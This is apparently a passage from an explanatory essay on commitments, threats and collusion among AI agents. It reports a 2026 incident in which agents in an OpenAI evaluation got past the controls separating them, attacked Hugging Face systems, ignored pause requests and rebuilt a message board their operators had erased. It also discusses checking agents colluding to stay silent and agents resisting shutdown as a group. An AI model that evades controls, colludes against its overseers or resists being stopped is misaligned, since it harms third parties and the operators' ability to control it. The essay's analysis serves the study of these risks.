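An agent does not need to control money for a trading partner to have something to claim if the agent fails, which weakens one argument for giving agents their own funds. The translation company could lock 30 in escrow for the retailer and pay the agent's running costs from a separate account. The retailer would have its security, and the company could still stop the agent at any time by closing that account.

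### Why binding powerful systems might prevent conflict

The stakes are higher if the parties are AI systems powerful enough to fight one another. Leskelä examines this case in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. She considers a future with several such systems, in which none can dominate the rest and no outside authority can enforce the law against all of them. She compares this future to relations between countries. According to standard theories of international relations, countries cannot avoid conflict indefinitely, mainly because they cannot reliably commit to peace, even when they would all prefer it.

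In an invented example, systems A and B share resources worth 100. If they fight now, A has a 60% chance of taking everything, and each loses 10 from the fighting itself. B is growing, and within a year it will be able to leave A with only 20.

| | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Wait, with no binding agreement | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Binding agreement to split 55 to 45 | 55 | 45 | 100 |

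A and B would both do better under the agreement than in a fight. But if B can break its promise once it is stronger, A expects 20 from waiting and 50 from attacking, so it attacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions a similar hypothesis about the First World War, in which Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly commit to restraint.

Even without a fight, systems that cannot trust one another spend resources on preparing for one and miss opportunities to trade. Leskelä suggests that AI systems might avoid these losses if they became much better than people at making credible commitments. She considers several ways they might do so:

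- **Reading each other's design.** Current AI systems are too opaque for this, but later ones might redesign themselves to be readable. A system could still hide something elsewhere before letting others inspect it.
- **Building an arbitrator.** The systems could jointly build a far more capable one that checks whether each means what it promises. It would need no power to punish, but it might cost more to run than the agreements were worth. Greater capability might not be enough either. Researchers still can't explain most of what a worm's 302 neurons do.
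- **Vouching for each other.** If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, A and C can make agreements through B.

These are conceptual proposals, and she doubts that any of them would clearly work. An arbitrator would also create a new dependence. If judging the agents' honesty required a system far more capable than they are, neither the agents nor the people behind them could easily check its verdicts.

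A system's promises are harder to believe if its operators can override it, because the other side then has to trust the operators as well as the system. An agreement could require both sides' operators to consent to any override, but the operators of a faulty system would then need their rival's permission to stop it. A less restrictive rule would let either side pause both systems for a short time. Neither side could gain an advantage during a pause, but one side could still obstruct the other by pausing repeatedly.

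### Threats and races to commit

Leskelä also acknowledges that commitments make threats more feasible, which could cause heavy losses whatever goals a system has. Even a commitment to do something helpful can create this danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a hacker who locks a victim's files and offers to restore them for a ransom. Suppose the files are worth 100 to the victim. A victim who sees a 30% chance that the hacker will keep the promise will pay at most 30. If an escrow contract guarantees that payment unlocks the files, the victim will pay up to 100, so attacking becomes more profitable.

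A binding commitment also makes it easier to threaten harm. A threat that costs 5 to carry out is hard to believe, since the attacker gains nothing by spending the 5 after the victim has refused. A program that automatically carries out the threat removes this doubt. The report also warns that AI-controlled weapons could make threats credible even when the demands are complicated.

In bargaining, each side may want to commit before the other does. Suppose the translations are worth 600 to the retailer and cost the translation company 200 to produce, so any price in between benefits both. If the retailer's agent irrevocably commits to paying no more than 250, the translation agent's best response is to accept 250. If the translation agent commits first to a minimum of 550, the retailer's best response is to pay 550. If both commit before hearing from the other, no price satisfies both, and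 the companies lose the combined 400 they would have gained from a deal.

This is a small example of what *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls a "commitment race". A manager who could revoke one of the two commitments would save the deal. But if the other side had known that the manager could do this, it would have had less reason to give in.

Commitments can also be triggered by mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. Its purpose was to deter an attack, but people would have had little chance to override it once it was triggered. In a network of agents, a few such mistakes could set off many other commitments. If every company's agent has promised to stop work when its supplier stops, one false alarm could halt the whole supply chain.

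The same report notes that the ability to commit generally benefits whoever has it, if they use it carefully. But an agent can commit to being generous in a way that others exploit. The report's example is a restaurant chain's offer of unlimited shrimp, which some people blamed for the chain's bankruptcy.

### Harm to outsiders and collusion

Compensation between the parties doesn't cover harm to anyone else. When the translation company halts its agent, the deposit goes to the retailer, and none of it goes to the customers whose data leaked. The two companies could agree on a faster but less secure way of working because other people bear the risk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that agents could use commitment devices to shift risks and costs onto others in this way.

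Cooperation between agents can itself be harmful. Agents collude when they cooperate for their own ends against the purpose of the people who deployed them. Price-fixing is the familiar example in markets, but agents can also collude when AI developers have them check one another's work. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if each agent would gain by reporting the other, the two face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation means that both keep quiet. A contract that punished reporting would make this silence more stable, just as a contract that punishes cheating makes a sale more dependable.

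Agents that rely on one another might also come to act as a group that resists being stopped, even if none would resist alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises this possibility but calls its discussion of such group goals speculative. The deposits could also give people an ordinary financial reason to resist a shutdown. If halting one agent triggers payments by ten others, all ten principals have a financial reason to keep it running.

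### Coordination without contracts

In July 2026, agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI got around the controls that separated them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated how the agents worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack.

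The agents had conventions, such as naming an owner for a shared resource and posting "HOLD", "VETO" or "STOP", but no contracts, deposits or courts. In many cases other agents respected these conventions. When the owner of one piece of work stopped responding, for example, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

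Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure, and one recruiter asked an agent to "honor commit". But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment dropped its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too great.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale without enforceable agreements. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents in a market need them. These agents ran on the same or similar models, and most had the same goal of getting a passing score on tasks that many of them could not solve. Unlike the retailer and the translation company, they had little to gain by cheating one another. METR found only a few examples of trade, such as two agents that each ran a background process to help the other.

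The incident also cannot show whether enforceable contracts would have made the attack more effective or easier to stop, since no agent had one. The investigation itself was limited because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, and because the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The reports give more evidence of how hard it can be to stop a group of agents. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents had been using to communicate, which erased an earlier message board, but the agents had a new one within days. One agent recognised that a planned action was unauthorised and paused, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Activity fell sharply only on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once for reasons METR could not determine. The next day, Hugging Face shut out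 the remaining agents. People could control the agents by cutting off their computing or access, but not through the agents' own "STOP" convention.

### Limiting what agents can promise and know

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends specifying which kinds of binding commitments agents may make, and in which settings. It cites efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command and suggests that people should keep a role in other high-stakes settings too. Courts and escrow companies could apply such limits by refusing to enforce certain agreements. One possible rule follows Castelfranchi's view that no commitment exists until the creditor accepts it. This would exclude most threats, but not the hacker's offer to restore the files, which the victim accepts. To exclude that offer, whoever applies the rule would also have to consider how the bargain came about.

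These limits work only where somebody can refuse to enforce a deal. A smart contract that nobody can update will carry out a ransom deal just as it would a sale. Refusing enforcement also won't stop agents that share a goal, as the July incident shows, but it could make collusion harder for agents with conflicting interests. The price truces in the vending simulation, for example, collapsed because nothing enforced them.

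Reputation could replace some binding commitments. The same report argues that reputation favours cooperation over coercion, because an agent that wants to be known for carrying out threats has to accept the losses from doing so and avoid punishment afterwards. But reputation depends on monitoring agents and the people who deploy them, which threatens privacy. The report therefore recommends research on cryptographic methods that could verify a claim without exposing the data behind it.

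Disclosure rules could also require a contract to state who can halt each agent, what a halt would cost and which other commitments it would trigger. A regulator could then see, for example, that halting one agent would trigger payments by ten companies. The regulator should not publish everything, however, because a public list of agreed prices would help a cartel catch members that undercut it.

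*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests enforced pauses in fast markets when behaviour passes certain limits. In May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and a temporary halt in trading gave people time to react. High-speed trading programs contributed to the fall, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. Contracts between agents would have to allow for such pauses, for example by moving every deadline back an hour when a regulator stops the market for an hour. Nobody would then forfeit a deposit for obeying the regulator, but a retailer that needs its files by noon would still get them late.

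Limiting what agents know about each other is another way to discourage collusion, since Duclaux and colleagues found that programs with more information about one another sustained more cooperation. An AI developer could keep a checking agent from knowing which model it is checking. But the retailer needs to know which agent it is paying and what that agent can do, so the same restriction would damage ordinary trade.

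Hiding information from agents may also be less effective when they are copies of one model. In the July incident, METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. METR suggests this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Such agents may predict one another fairly well even if nobody tells them anything.
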